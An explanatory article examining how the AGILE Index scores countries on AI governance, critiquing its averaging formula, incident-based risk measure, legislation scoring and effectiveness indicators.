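# How the AGILE Index scores national AI governance

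## What the index measures and the principle behind it

The AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index, or AGILE Index, scores countries from 0 to 100 on how they develop and govern artificial intelligence. A research team in Beijing led by Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, publishes it. It is a composite index, which Saisana and Tarantola (2002) define as a mathematical combination of a set of indicators. They add that the indicators are often a compromise between accuracy and the cost of collecting information. The AGILE Index compares and ranks countries on AI governance, as the indices covered in the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* do in fields such as industrial competitiveness or innovation.

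### Editions and producers

The AGILE Index has two editions. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) came out in February 2024. It used 39 indicators and covered 14 countries: the G7, the five original BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) followed in July 2025, with 43 indicators and 40 countries. It appears to be the latest edition as of December 2026. The *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, published in July 2026 by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, has a similar name but comes from a different Chinese team and is not a new edition of the AGILE Index.

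The first edition came from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance at the Institute of Automation. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment joined them for the second. Zeng founded or directs all four, so the longer list does not mean that more independent parties produced the scores. Zeng also sits on China's national AI governance committee and has served on UN and UNESCO expert bodies on AI.

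A grant from the National Science and Technology Major Project of China paid for both editions of the index, and the Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission contributed to the second. In 2024 the United States came first with 72.3 points and China second with 68.5; in 2025 they swapped places. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to a looser policy on AI legislation, and cite the repeal of Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's order on safe AI. A publicly funded Chinese team that places China first has an obvious conflict of interest. However, the same national grant paid for the edition that ranked the United States first, and the team publishes its scoring rules, so outsiders can check at least part of the result.

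### Pillars, dimensions and indicators

The index has three levels. The top level consists of four pillars, each scored from 0 to 100. The pillars are divided into dimensions, of which there were 17 in 2025, and each dimension has one or more indicators. For example, AI Legislation Status (D11), a dimension of the governance instruments pillar, has three indicators: one for comprehensive AI laws, one for laws on particular fields such as autonomous driving, and one for data protection laws that are relevant to AI.

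The table's explanations of a high score come from Zeng and colleagues (2024). The indicator counts are totals from the 2025 list.

| Pillar | Dimensions (2025) | Indicators (2025) | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI Development Level | D1–D3 | 9 | Research on a larger scale, better infrastructure, a more mature industry |
| 2. AI Governance Environment | D4–D5 | 4 | Fewer governance challenges, and better general conditions for meeting them |
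| 3. AI Governance Instruments | D6–D12 | 13 | A fuller and more varied set of tools, such as strategies, laws and standards |
| 4. AI Governance Effectiveness | D13–D17 | 17 | Public trust in AI, open data and algorithms, active research on governance |

A high score on the second pillar, governance environment, means that a country faces less AI risk or is better equipped in general to cope with it, not that it governs AI more. One of the pillar's two dimensions, AI Risk Exposure, is based on a count of recorded AI incidents, and the team subtracts that dimension's score from 100 before averaging. A country that uses little AI, and where few incidents reach the databases, can therefore score well on this pillar without having done anything about AI.

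The results fit this reading. In 2024, China, the United States and the United Kingdom had high total scores but low governance environment scores, which Zeng and colleagues interpreted as a sign of heavier governance pressure. In 2025, high-income countries averaged 71 on this pillar and middle-income countries averaged 72, although high-income countries scored 20 points higher on governance instruments.

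### The link to the UNESCO Recommendation

Zeng and colleagues link every dimension of the 2025 index to at least one article of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an international text on what states should do about AI. For 12 of the 17 dimensions, they also cite UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, a companion tool that countries use to assess how prepared they are. According to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, all 193 member states adopted the Recommendation, so the index uses a standard that most of its 40 countries have accepted. The 2025 edition lists only the United States and Israel as not having signed, and neither was a UNESCO member in 2021.

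Some dimensions match the articles cited for them much more closely than others. Article 50 calls for states to introduce frameworks for impact assessment, and dimension D9 measures this directly by recording whether a government has such a mechanism. Article 117 is about agreements between governments, schools, industry and unions to close skill gaps, but the index cites it for AI Industry Vitality (D3), whose indicators are private investment in AI and the number of newly funded AI companies. Article 83 encourages international cooperation on AI, while the dimension attached to it (D1) counts each country's own publications, researchers, patents and large AI systems.

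The indicators generally fit the articles of UNESCO's Recommendation well in the instruments pillar and loosely in the development pillar. The articles show that UNESCO considers a subject relevant, but the team chooses the indicators and sets each subject's weight itself.

### The matching principle and the total score

Both editions start from the design principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development." In 2024, Zeng and colleagues explained that the principle is meant to prevent both too little governance, which lets AI develop without control and may harm society, and too much, which stifles innovation. In the 2025 edition, they put more emphasis on adapting governance as AI passes through different phases.

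On this view, a country with a small AI sector needs less governance than a country with a large one, and any country can have too much or too little. An index built on this idea would presumably give its best scores to countries whose governance fits their development.

The total score does not do this. It is the plain average of the four pillars:

Total = (Development + Environment + Instruments + Effectiveness) / 4

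Three invented countries show the consequence. The calculation follows the published rule, but the example is not from the reports.

| Country | Development | Environment | Instruments | Effectiveness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 55 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 55 |

Country A has a large AI sector and few tools to govern it, which is the first failure the principle is meant to prevent. Country B has many strategies and laws but a small sector, and may be an example of the second. In country C, the level of governance matches the level of development. All three score 55. These numbers are plausible, since actual development scores in 2025 ranged from 9.2 to 94.2 and instruments scores from 10.7 to 99.9.

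A country's total can even rise as its development and governance move further out of balance. Suppose A's development score rises from 90 to 98 and its governance stays the same. The gap between development and instruments widens from 60 points to 68, but the total rises two points to 57. B would gain the same two points by adding still more instruments. The formula never deducts points for too little or too much governance as such.

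The second pillar partly offsets the gain from AI development, because more AI tends to bring more recorded incidents, which lower the governance environment score. But risk exposure is only half of that pillar, or an eighth of the total, while development makes up a quarter. If A's risk exposure score rose by 8 points along with its development score, its environment score would fall by 4 and its total would still rise, to 56. This reduction would be the same if A had excellent laws, so it does not depend on mismatch.

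Subtracting a quarter of the gap between development and instruments would make the total follow the principle. A and B would then drop to 40, C would stay at 55, and A's extra 8 points of development would not raise its total until its instruments caught up.

However, such a formula would compare scores on different scales. Development scores largely reflect how a country stands relative to the others in the index, while most of the instruments indicators record whether something exists, such as a strategy or a law. A score of 50 therefore means something different on each scale, and equal scores would not prove that governance fits development. This may be a fair reason to prefer the plain average, but the 2025 methodology gives no reason for weighting the pillars equally.

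### Reading the profile instead: the four country types

One possible reply is that readers should look for mismatch in the four pillar scores, which the AGILE Index reports next to the total. A and B have very different pillar scores. An outside assessment, the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025), similarly says the index's real value lies in the gaps it reveals rather than in the ranking.

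Zeng and colleagues take this route themselves when they sort the 40 countries of the 2025 edition into four types by their pillar scores:

- **All-round Leaders** score high and evenly on all four pillars. The examples are the United States, Singapore, China and the United Kingdom.
- **Governance Overachievers**, such as France, South Korea and Canada, have strong governance environments and instruments but lag somewhat in AI research and development and in effectiveness.
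- **Governance Shortfallers**, such as Ireland, Israel and New Zealand, advance quickly in AI research and application while their governance tools and policy frameworks trail behind.
- **Foundation Seekers**, such as India and South Africa, score lower on every pillar, and are weakest in development and instruments.

The reply is good but incomplete. The Shortfallers are real-world versions of country A, and a reader who saw only their totals would miss this. But the types apply the principle in only one direction. Under the principle, governance may be excessive when a country's instruments are ahead of its development. The report gives such countries a complimentary label and has no type for excessive governance.

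The Foundation Seekers are also a problem for the principle. Their development and instruments are both low, so on a literal reading the two match. The report nevertheless describes a dual shortfall that these countries urgently need to repair. That advice is sensible, but it seems to rest on the standard that more of both is better, which is also built into the average.

The types are descriptions more than measurements. The 2025 methodology gives no rule or cut-off for assigning a country to a type, and the groupings changed from the previous year. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues used three types, based on differences in governance environment, and counted Canada and France among the countries with even scores. In 2025, both were classed as Overachievers, while China, the United States and the United Kingdom, which had been set apart in 2024 by their low environment scores, were classed as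 having even scores. Some of these shifts may reflect real change, but adding 26 countries also changed the comparison, and readers can't separate the two effects from the labels alone.

### A separate index on AI safety

The same team has built a second index on the AGILE framework, and the two are easy to confuse. In February 2025, between the two AGILE editions, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) published the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which scores 40 countries on their readiness for AI safety problems, using six pillars and 12 dimensions. Two of the pillars, governance environment and governance instruments, come from AGILE but cover only safety here. The other four are national safety institutions, safety research, international participation, and "existential safety preemption", meaning plans against risks to humanity's survival. The team found no country with a government strategy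 for existential safety preemption.

The *Global Index for AI Safety* has no pillar for AI development, so it can't be used to compare a country's governance with its development. Its scores are also not interchangeable with AGILE scores. Sweden scores between 50 and 60 in the AGILE Index 2025 but 21.9 in the safety index. The United States has the highest safety index score at 76.0, followed by the United Kingdom (74.6) and China (72.7).

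## AI development and the governance environment

The first two pillars describe a country's circumstances more than its AI policy.

### The nine development indicators

The development pillar consists mostly of counts. For eight of the nine indicators, Zeng and colleagues combine a country's total with the ratio of that total to its population or GDP, so small countries can also score well.

| Indicator | Ratio to | Source in the 2025 edition | Period |
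|---|---|---|---|
| D1.1 AI publications | Population | DBLP, an online bibliography of computer science | April 2024 to March 2025 |
| D1.2 Active AI researchers | Population | DBLP (authors of at least one AI paper) | April 2024 to March 2025 |
| D1.3 Granted AI patents | Population | World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | April 2024 to March 2025, plus a 2024 dataset on generative AI |
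| D1.4 Large-scale AI systems | GDP | Epoch, a research group that tracks AI models | All systems up to March 2025 |
| D2.1 Data centers | Population | Data Center Map, an online directory | March 2025 |
| D2.2 Supercomputing performance | Population | TOP500, a list of the fastest supercomputers | November 2024 |
| D2.3 Level of information and communication technology | None | Index of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | 2024 |
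| D3.1 Private investment in AI | GDP | Stanford's AI Index 2025 | 2024 |
| D3.2 Newly funded AI companies | GDP | Stanford's AI Index 2025 | 2024 |

China leads in granted AI patents, while the United States leads in supercomputing, data centers, private investment and newly funded companies. Together they account for about 60% of the 40 countries' AI publications, active researchers and large-scale systems. Because the same two countries are far ahead in data from several unrelated sources, this finding is more reliable than one based on any single indicator.

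The counts are a poor measure of quality, since an obscure paper adds as much as an influential one. The count of large-scale systems is also cumulative, so it gives outdated models the same weight as new ones.

### How AI papers are identified and assigned to countries

DBLP covers all of computer science, so the team picks out the papers on AI. A paper qualifies if it appeared in a journal or conference on a list of AI venues from AMiner, a literature database, or if its title contains a keyword such as "machine learning", "neural networks" or "Bayesian models".

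This is a reasonable way to sort hundreds of thousands of papers, but it misclassifies some. It counts a purely statistical paper as AI if the title mentions a Bayesian model, and it may miss a paper on chatbots in a general computing journal if the title has none of the keywords. Such errors affect the comparison only if they are more common in some countries than in others, and the 2025 methodology gives no error rates.

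The team assigns each author to a country by the institutional address in the paper. Zeng and colleagues call this the author's nationality, but it is the country where the author works, so an Indian researcher at a Canadian university counts for Canada. That suits an index of national AI sectors. If a paper gives no address, the team infers the country from the author's network of collaborators, which is less reliable for people who mostly write with colleagues abroad. The same procedure supplies data for the governance effectiveness pillar, so any errors affect that pillar too.

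### What the development pillar misses

The biggest gap is probably in how the index measures computing power. D2.1 counts data centers regardless of size or purpose, so a small building that hosts company websites counts as much as a campus full of AI chips. D2.2 measures performance, but only for machines on the TOP500 list. Owners submit their machines voluntarily, and the ranking uses a benchmark from scientific computing. Many of the clusters companies use to train AI models never appear on the list.

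According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), large-scale computing power remains concentrated in a few countries. A count of buildings may make countries look more alike than they are.

The directory used in the first edition seems to miss many Chinese data centers. Zeng and colleagues found that China had only 2.5% of the 14 countries' data centers, which put it in ninth place, and called this a concerning gap. But 2.5% of roughly 3,000 data centers is about 75, which seems too few for a country of 1.4 billion people.

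The 2025 edition also appears to contain a unit error. It gives the 40 countries' combined supercomputing power as over 11,500 exaflop/s, more than a thousand times the 9,000 petaflop/s reported for 14 countries a year earlier. The intended unit was presumably petaflop/s. If the error is only in the text, it does not affect the scores.

Two other omissions affect comparisons between countries. D3.1 covers only private investment, so a country where the state pays for much of the AI sector gets no credit for that money. The pillar also measures AI production far more than AI use, so a country whose hospitals and businesses rely on foreign AI systems can score low on development and still have a lot of AI use to govern.

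### The replacement of Tortoise's data

The first edition relied heavily on the Global AI Index, a competing ranking by the British news company Tortoise Media. Zeng and colleagues list Tortoise as a source for 14 of the 39 indicators, including seven of the nine on development. For four of those seven (patents, company funding, startups and listed companies), Tortoise was the only source. The 2025 edition doesn't list Tortoise as a source for any indicator.

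The new sources are an improvement. They are closer to the original records, and when one index borrows much of its data from another, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. But the change makes it hard to compare AI development between the two editions, as the published totals show.

| Total | 2024 edition (14 countries) | 2025 edition (40 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| People working in AI | Over 2 million "professionals" | Over 420,000 active researchers |
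| AI papers | Over 1 million | Over 200,000 |
| Granted AI patents | Nearly 100,000 | Over 16,000 |
| AI systems | Nearly 500 "significant" systems | 375 "large-scale" systems |

The 2025 figures for people, papers and patents cover a single year, whereas the 2024 edition states no period and evidently covers a longer one. The drop of four-fifths in the figures, despite the addition of 26 countries, therefore doesn't mean that AI research shrank by that much. The definitions also changed, so the United Kingdom's share is around 10% of significant systems in 2024 but 5.3% of large-scale systems in 2025. The two reports don't show how much of that drop comes from the new definition, the additional countries or a real decline.

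The index also changed its industry indicators, replacing the number of startups with the number of newly funded companies and dropping the indicator for companies listed on stock exchanges. Zeng and colleagues say they improved year-on-year comparison for indicators with consistent definitions. In the development pillar, supercomputing performance is the clearest candidate for such comparison, because both editions take it from TOP500.

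### General readiness for governance

Overall Governance Readiness (D5), one half of the governance environment pillar, combines eight existing international measures into three indicators:

- **Governance (D5.1)** uses the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which cover matters such as the rule of law and control of corruption, and the UN's Human Development Index.
- **Digital development (D5.2)** uses a cybersecurity index from the ITU, the Global Data Barometer, the World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index, and two UN indices on online government and citizen participation.
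- **Sustainable development (D5.3)** uses the *Sustainable Development Report 2024*, which tracks progress on the UN's development goals.

None of these measures is specific to AI. A country with honest courts, good online services and a healthy population scores well even if its government has never considered AI. This fits D5's stated purpose of recording favorable conditions for governing AI, and it seems plausible that a capable state will handle AI better than a weak one.

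D5 scores largely follow national wealth. Most high-income countries score above the middle-income ones, with Denmark and Finland among the leaders. China scores near the lower end but does well on governance instruments and effectiveness. Zeng and colleagues conclude that general readiness is not a precondition for AI governance.

### Recorded incidents and the governance burden

AI Risk Exposure (D4) has a single indicator: the number of recorded AI incidents, both in total and relative to GDP. The data come from four databases:

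- OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, or AIM, finds incidents automatically in news reports.
- The AI Incident Database relies on human editors. It held just over 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).
- The AIAAIC Repository covers controversies as well as incidents, and includes algorithms and automation in general.
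- The AI Governance Observatory belongs to a platform called AI Governance Online.

The number of recorded incidents depends greatly on how they are collected. AIM already held 7,198 records at the start of 2024, more than nine times as many as the AI Incident Database had later that year.

Zeng and colleagues subtract the D4 score because, they say, more incidents make AI governance more urgent and so add to a country's governance burden. The subtraction makes sense if recorded incidents measure that burden well.

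Using databases other than AIM, Zeng and colleagues found in 2024 that the United States accounted for 67% of incidents involving the 14 countries, followed by China with 9.3% and the United Kingdom with 6.5%. They wrote that the gap needed further investigation, particularly given the leading American role in AI development. The 2025 edition keeps the indicator but reports no such investigation.

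Some of the gap is probably real, because a country that builds and uses more AI has more opportunities for harm. But differences in reporting could also produce a gap. Suppose two countries of equal size each have 100 harmful incidents in a year. A free press that publishes in English covers 60 of them in one country, while the press in the other covers 10. The first country then has six times as many recorded incidents for the same amount of harm, and dividing by GDP doesn't correct for this. Since D4 makes up an eighth of the total score, a 40-point difference on it would put the country with better reporting five points behind overall.

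### What the databases say about reporting bias

The OECD acknowledges in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) that its records are likely to be only a subset of incidents worldwide and that it does not verify the news reports. It now labels AIM a "media discourse monitor". Until November 2024, the system behind AIM processed over 150,000 English-language articles a day, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*. An incident that only Thai or Portuguese newspapers covered would have had little chance of being counted.

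The AI Incident Database has a similar bias, which its editors are trying to correct. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, described targeted searches of news from the Balkans and southeastern Europe that found cases the database had missed. These included several deepfake scams in Croatia from 2023 and 2024, in which fake videos of public figures advertised products. The editors added the scams in 2026, after the AGILE team had collected its data in March 2025. Under the D4 rule, better searches lower a country's score even when nothing in the country has changed.

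Researchers who work with the AI Incident Database give the same warning. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of how people and companies respond to AI harms, describes its statistics as "heavily impacted by sampling bias". The MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies the same reports, attributes some of the bias to voluntary reporting. Accuracy is also a concern because, according to Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), the database records publicly documented allegations and does not independently judge every claim.

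Assigning incidents to countries adds more uncertainty. In the AIM data for 2023, Zeng and colleagues counted 1,681 incidents from the 14 countries, which was 83% of those with a known country. That implies about 2,025 of the 4,409 total incidents had a known country, so more than half could not affect any country's score.

AIM now uses a language model to identify each event's country, but some events have no natural location. In October 2026, AIM listed flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, once under the United Kingdom and once under the United States. It also listed a Goldman Sachs forecast of job losses as an American hazard, meaning a potential harm.

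### The rise in incidents in 2024

Zeng and colleagues report that AIM recorded about 4,000 more incidents in 2024 than in 2023, a rise of 104%, and see this as a sign that robust governance is urgently needed. Recorded incidents in the United States rose by 80%, and its share of the total fell from 31% to 27%. These figures cannot be compared with the 67% share in the first edition, which came from other databases and covered only 14 countries.

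Part of the rise may come from how the OECD collects the data. In November 2024, the OECD replaced its classifier with language models and began to reclassify past records. The figures for earlier years also seem to have changed. The first edition gave 4,409 incidents for 2023, but if 4,000 additional incidents are a 104% rise, the 2023 total was about 3,850.

The volume of AI news also matters when interpreting incident counts. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation of the OECD's data, found that the share was stable and the absolute number rose. Harm may still have increased, since wider use of AI presumably produces both more harm and more news, but these findings mean that a doubling of records is not reliable evidence that harm has doubled.

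### Can the subtraction be defended?

The best defense of D4 is that it measures demand for governance, and that press coverage is a legitimate part of that demand. A government whose newspapers report AI scandals every week faces pressure to act, regardless of how many incidents go unreported in other countries.

This defense works for political pressure but not for risk exposure, which D4 is supposed to measure. People in a country with a weak press still suffer the harms that nobody reports, and their government has less information to help prevent them, so its burden is, if anything, heavier.

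Dividing each country's incidents by its volume of AI news would remove some of the bias, and the OECD already shows worldwide incidents as a percentage of all AI events. Without this adjustment, the bias may get worse, because the OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities to AIM. Under the index's current rule, a country could then lose points because its courts and regulators pursue AI harms.

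## Governance instruments and governance effectiveness

The governance instruments pillar records which AI policies, laws and institutions a country has. The governance effectiveness pillar is meant to show how well they work.

### The seven instrument dimensions

| Dimension | Indicators | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| D6 AI Strategy & Planning | 4 | A national AI strategy, and three features of its content |
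| D7 AI Governance Bodies | 1 | A body that the government has set up or designated to oversee AI |
| D8 AI Principles & Norms | 1 | National principles for AI |
| D9 AI Impact Assessment | 1 | A government mechanism for assessing the effects of AI systems |
| D10 AI Standards & Certification | 1 | National standards and certification for AI |
| D11 AI Legislation Status | 3 | Laws on AI in general, on particular fields of AI, and on data protection |
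| D12 Global AI Governance Engagement | 2 | Participation in international agreements and in the ISO committee on AI standards |

For the 2024 edition, Zeng and colleagues took most of this information from a survey with help from local experts. In 2025, they switched to desk research, searching public documents up to March 2025 themselves. This is easier to do for 40 countries, and outsiders can look up the same documents. But a local expert may know that a governance body exists only on paper, which a search of official websites is unlikely to reveal. In the 2025 methodology, they also don't mention a second reader checking their judgments.

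The 2025 edition dropped two numerical indicators: government spending on AI and the number of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test financial AI under supervision. Outside D12, the pillar now consists almost entirely of yes-or-no questions.

D12 covers nine international agreements and meetings, including the UNESCO Recommendation and the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom. France, Japan and South Korea took part in all nine. None is legally binding, and some come from groups that most countries can't join, such as the G20.

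### How strategies are scored

A country gets 100 points on D6.1 if it has published a national AI strategy and 0 if it hasn't. The other three indicators also give either 0 or 100, based on the country's latest or most representative strategy:

- **D6.2** requires measurable targets or specific, workable plans.
- **D6.3** requires an emphasis on training, public awareness and student enrollment.
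- **D6.4** requires the strategy to address ethical risks and values specifically.

A strategy with one measurable target therefore scores as well on D6.2 as a strategy with 50.

All 40 countries have a strategy, so D6.1 does not distinguish between them. This is partly due to the choice of countries. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found a national AI policy or an equivalent in only 73 of 135 countries.

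D6.1 still adds points. The lowest instruments score in 2025 was 10.7, which corresponds to about 75 points in total across the seven dimensions. If the pillar uses plain averages, as the published rules suggest, 25 of those 75 points came from D6.1. (This is a calculation from the rules, and the index does not publish it.)

### The rules for AI laws

| Indicator | 100 points | 50 points | 0 points |
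|---|---|---|---|
| D11.1 Comprehensive AI law | A national law in effect, or a regional law that the country implements | A public draft, or a law that has passed but is not yet in effect | No public draft, or only a regional law still in development |
| D11.2 Law on a particular field of AI | A published law | Not used | No such law |
| D11.3 Data protection law relevant to AI | A law with AI provisions, or clear evidence that a general law covers AI cases | Not used | No such law |

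The AGILE Index counts legally binding executive orders and court precedents as law, but not state or provincial laws. Zeng and colleagues found that 26 of the 40 countries had a comprehensive law or were working on one, 11 had a law on a particular field, and 24 had a relevant data protection law.

These rules differ from those of the first edition, which excluded regional laws. Under that 2024 rule, Germany and Italy would have received no points for the EU's AI Act on the main legislation indicator. The first edition also listed India's Information Technology Act of 2000 as a national law related to AI, whereas the new rules normally exclude general technology laws.

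The scoring of the United States is unclear. Zeng and colleagues give it as an example of a full score of 100 on D11.1, because it has a comprehensive law in effect and others in development, but they don't name the law. They also say that the repeal of Executive Order 14110 lowered one of the country's indicator scores. If that indicator is D11.1, the two statements contradict each other.

### South Korea, the EU and Norway

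South Korea passed its Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence in December 2024 and planned to implement it in January 2026. The law was not yet in effect when the AGILE team collected its data in March 2025, so South Korea got 50 on D11.1. Under the same rule, it would get 100 once the law took effect.

EU members got 100 because the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) had entered into force on 1 August 2024. But the Act applies in stages. In March 2025, only the first stage applied, mainly bans on certain uses of AI and a duty to promote AI literacy. The general application date was August 2026, so a European company that used AI to screen job applicants had no duties yet under the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

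It still has none in December 2026. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The regulation moved the start date of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The rules for AI embedded in products will follow on 2 August 2028, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. New bans under the Act did take effect on 2 December 2026, according to Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

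If South Korea kept to its plan, its law took effect almost two years before the EU's high-risk rules will, yet the index gave South Korea half as many points as EU members. The date a law enters into force is easy to verify, which is a good reason to use it, but it is a poor guide to how much of the law applies. Giving EU members 50 points until the Act's main duties applied would have been more consistent.

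Zeng and colleagues appear to be wrong in listing Norway among the countries enforcing the AI Act. Norway is not an EU member, so the Act must first become part of the European Economic Area Agreement, which extends the single market to Norway. According to *The EU AI Act*, a guide by the Norwegian law firm BAHR, this has not happened, and Norway has no AI law of its own in force.

The Norwegian Government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* set a target of late summer 2026 for the national law. The government missed that target and now hopes to put a bill before parliament in spring 2027. In *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*, Teige (2026) reports that the government opened a consultation on the EU's amendments on 30 October 2026.

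Norway published its draft law in June 2025, three months after the AGILE team collected its data. Under the index's rules, Norway should have scored 0 on D11.1 at the time and would score 50 now. If it received 100, its total was about 1.2 points too high, as calculated from the published rules.

### Existence compared with action

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* goes a step further than AGILE and looks for evidence that governments have acted. For each of 17 policy areas, such as children's rights or impact assessments, a country can earn up to 22 points. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*, divide them as follows:

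- **Up to 16 points** for laws, policies and other frameworks. The type of document accounts for up to 12 of these. A guideline gets 7 and a draft gets 1, whereas a draft law gets half marks from AGILE.
- **Up to 6 points** for government initiatives, such as programs or institutions. A country gets two points for each initiative, up to a maximum of three.

AGILE's instruments pillar has no equivalent to the last 6 points. D6.2 measures whether a strategy contains a plan, but no indicator measures whether anyone carried it out.

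The difference matters because many governments seem not to follow up on their frameworks. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation for only 55% of active frameworks, and for 45% of those in developing countries. These figures can't be applied directly to AGILE's 40 countries, which are a smaller and probably richer group. The researchers also relied on public sources, so they may have missed some implementation. Still, if nearly half of active frameworks show no public evidence of implementation, having a framework is weak evidence that a government is acting on it.

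The *Global Index on Responsible AI* also deducts 4% to 10% from a country's score if its government has used AI in unacceptable ways, such as social scoring. It found credible evidence of such uses in 35 countries. AGILE's instruments pillar has no deduction for a government's own misuse of AI.

But even in this index, a country can earn almost three quarters of the policy points through documents alone. Adeleke and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not directly assess whether the measures achieve their aims.

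### The five effectiveness dimensions

AGILE does have a pillar for effectiveness, with 17 indicators in five dimensions.

| Dimension | What the indicators measure | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| D13 Public Understanding of AI | Math skills, online learning, searches about AI, awareness of AI | PISA school tests, Coursera, Google Trends, a 2024 Ipsos survey, OECD |
| D14 AI Social Acceptance | Public optimism and trust, companies' willingness to adopt AI | The Ipsos survey, OECD, a 2022 IBM index |
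| D15 AI Development Inclusivity | Women among AI researchers and young programmers; internet use by women, older people and people on low incomes | DBLP, the University of Oxford's Digital Gender Gaps project, OECD |
| D16 Data & Algorithm Openness | Popular open models and datasets, contributions to open-source AI projects | Hugging Face and GitHub, two platforms for sharing models and code |
| D17 AI Governance Research Activity | Papers on AI governance, on AI safety and security, and on AI for the UN's development goals | DBLP |

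Some of these sources only loosely match what the index uses them to measure. PISA tests the math skills of 15-year-olds, which are at best a foundation for understanding AI. IBM's data on companies date from 2022, before most of them could have tried ChatGPT.

The open-source figures also need explanation. Norway has 58,525 contributions to popular AI projects on GitHub, almost as many as China (62,789) and about four times as many as India (14,815). A few very active developers or projects could produce such a result in a small country. On Hugging Face, Zeng and colleagues credit China with 2,014 influential models, or 50.3% of the total. That implies a total of about 4,000 models, but they describe their source as the top 1,000 and don't explain the difference.

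### Do these indicators show that governance works?

None of the 17 indicators measures whether regulators enforce the rules, whether companies comply, or how much harm the rules prevent.

Zeng and colleagues justify their choice with the UNESCO Recommendation, which calls for AI literacy (Article 101), the participation of women and disadvantaged groups (Articles 91 and 105), open data (Article 75) and research on AI policy (Article 131). It also states that transparency can foster trust (Article 39). In the first edition, Zeng and colleagues added that this pillar would reflect how well countries implement their instruments.

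UNESCO treats these things as aims of AI policy, so a country that does well on them has achieved part of what the Recommendation asks for. But AI governance may not have produced the result. Older people may use the internet because it is cheap, and a country may publish many AI models because it has many AI companies. Open models can also both help and hinder governance, since outsiders can inspect them but anyone can remove their safeguards.

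Trust is especially ambiguous, since people may trust AI because regulators protect them well or because they have heard little about its harms. Countries score higher on indicator D14.2 when people expect AI to reduce online disinformation or leave it unchanged, so a public that is well informed about deepfakes could lower its country's effectiveness score.

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using ChatGPT to process the personal data of people in Italy, and it lifted the order at the end of April. Zeng and colleagues describe this in the first edition as evidence of the authority's importance, but Italy gets no credit for it under any effectiveness indicator. At most, such a case could help show that Italy's data protection law qualifies under D11.3.

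The AGILE Index cites Article 131 to justify counting papers. Under that article, states should monitor and evaluate their AI policies, and research is only one of the means listed, so the article would support a more direct measure than a count of papers.

### Scores by income group

The average pillar scores for 2025 also raise doubts about what the effectiveness pillar measures.

| Pillar | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
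|---|---|---|
| Development | 48 | 24 |
| Environment | 71 | 72 |
| Instruments | 58 | 38 |
| Effectiveness | 43 | 46 |

High-income countries have far more governance instruments than other countries but score slightly lower on effectiveness. This suggests that either the instruments achieve little or the effectiveness pillar mostly measures something other than their results.

The second explanation seems more likely. Zeng and colleagues attribute the middle-income group's advantage partly to higher social acceptance of AI. They find that awareness, trust and optimism generally fall as GDP per capita rises. Trust is high in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Mexico, while people in Sweden, the United States and France are more cautious. The Ipsos survey covered only adults who are online, and in poorer countries these adults may be better off than the population as a whole.

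The effectiveness pillar narrows the gap between the two groups. The averages above imply that high-income countries lead by about 10 points across all four pillars, and by about 14 points when effectiveness is excluded.

### The count of governance papers

About 3% to 4% of AI papers dealt with AI governance in the first edition, and about 14% did in the second. Most of this increase comes from a change in method.

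For the 2024 edition, Zeng and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "governance", "policy" and "ethics". They then used language models to group similar papers and remove irrelevant ones. For 2025, they searched only titles and used new keywords, including "for human", "transparency" and "privacy". They mention no step to remove irrelevant papers from the 2025 results.

The new keywords match many technical papers. A paper called "A Neural Network for Human Pose Estimation" would count as governance research, as would one on a faster algorithm for privacy-preserving machine learning.

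The 2025 edition also recalculates earlier years with the new method. The recalculated share of papers that match the keywords was already 10.4% in 2020 and rose to 14.4% in 2025. This increase is much smaller than a comparison of the two editions suggests, and some of it may reflect growing technical interest in privacy.

The older figure is doubtful too. In the first edition, Zeng and colleagues reported over 140,000 governance papers and over 1 million AI papers. If the AI total was close to 1 million, the share would be nearly 14%. A share of 3% to 4% would require at least 3.5 million AI papers.

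Governance papers are only one of three groups that D17 counts. Another is papers on AI for the UN's development goals, and their most common topic is health. A paper on detecting tumors with AI can therefore raise a country's governance effectiveness score, even if it has nothing to do with governance.

### The gender of AI researchers

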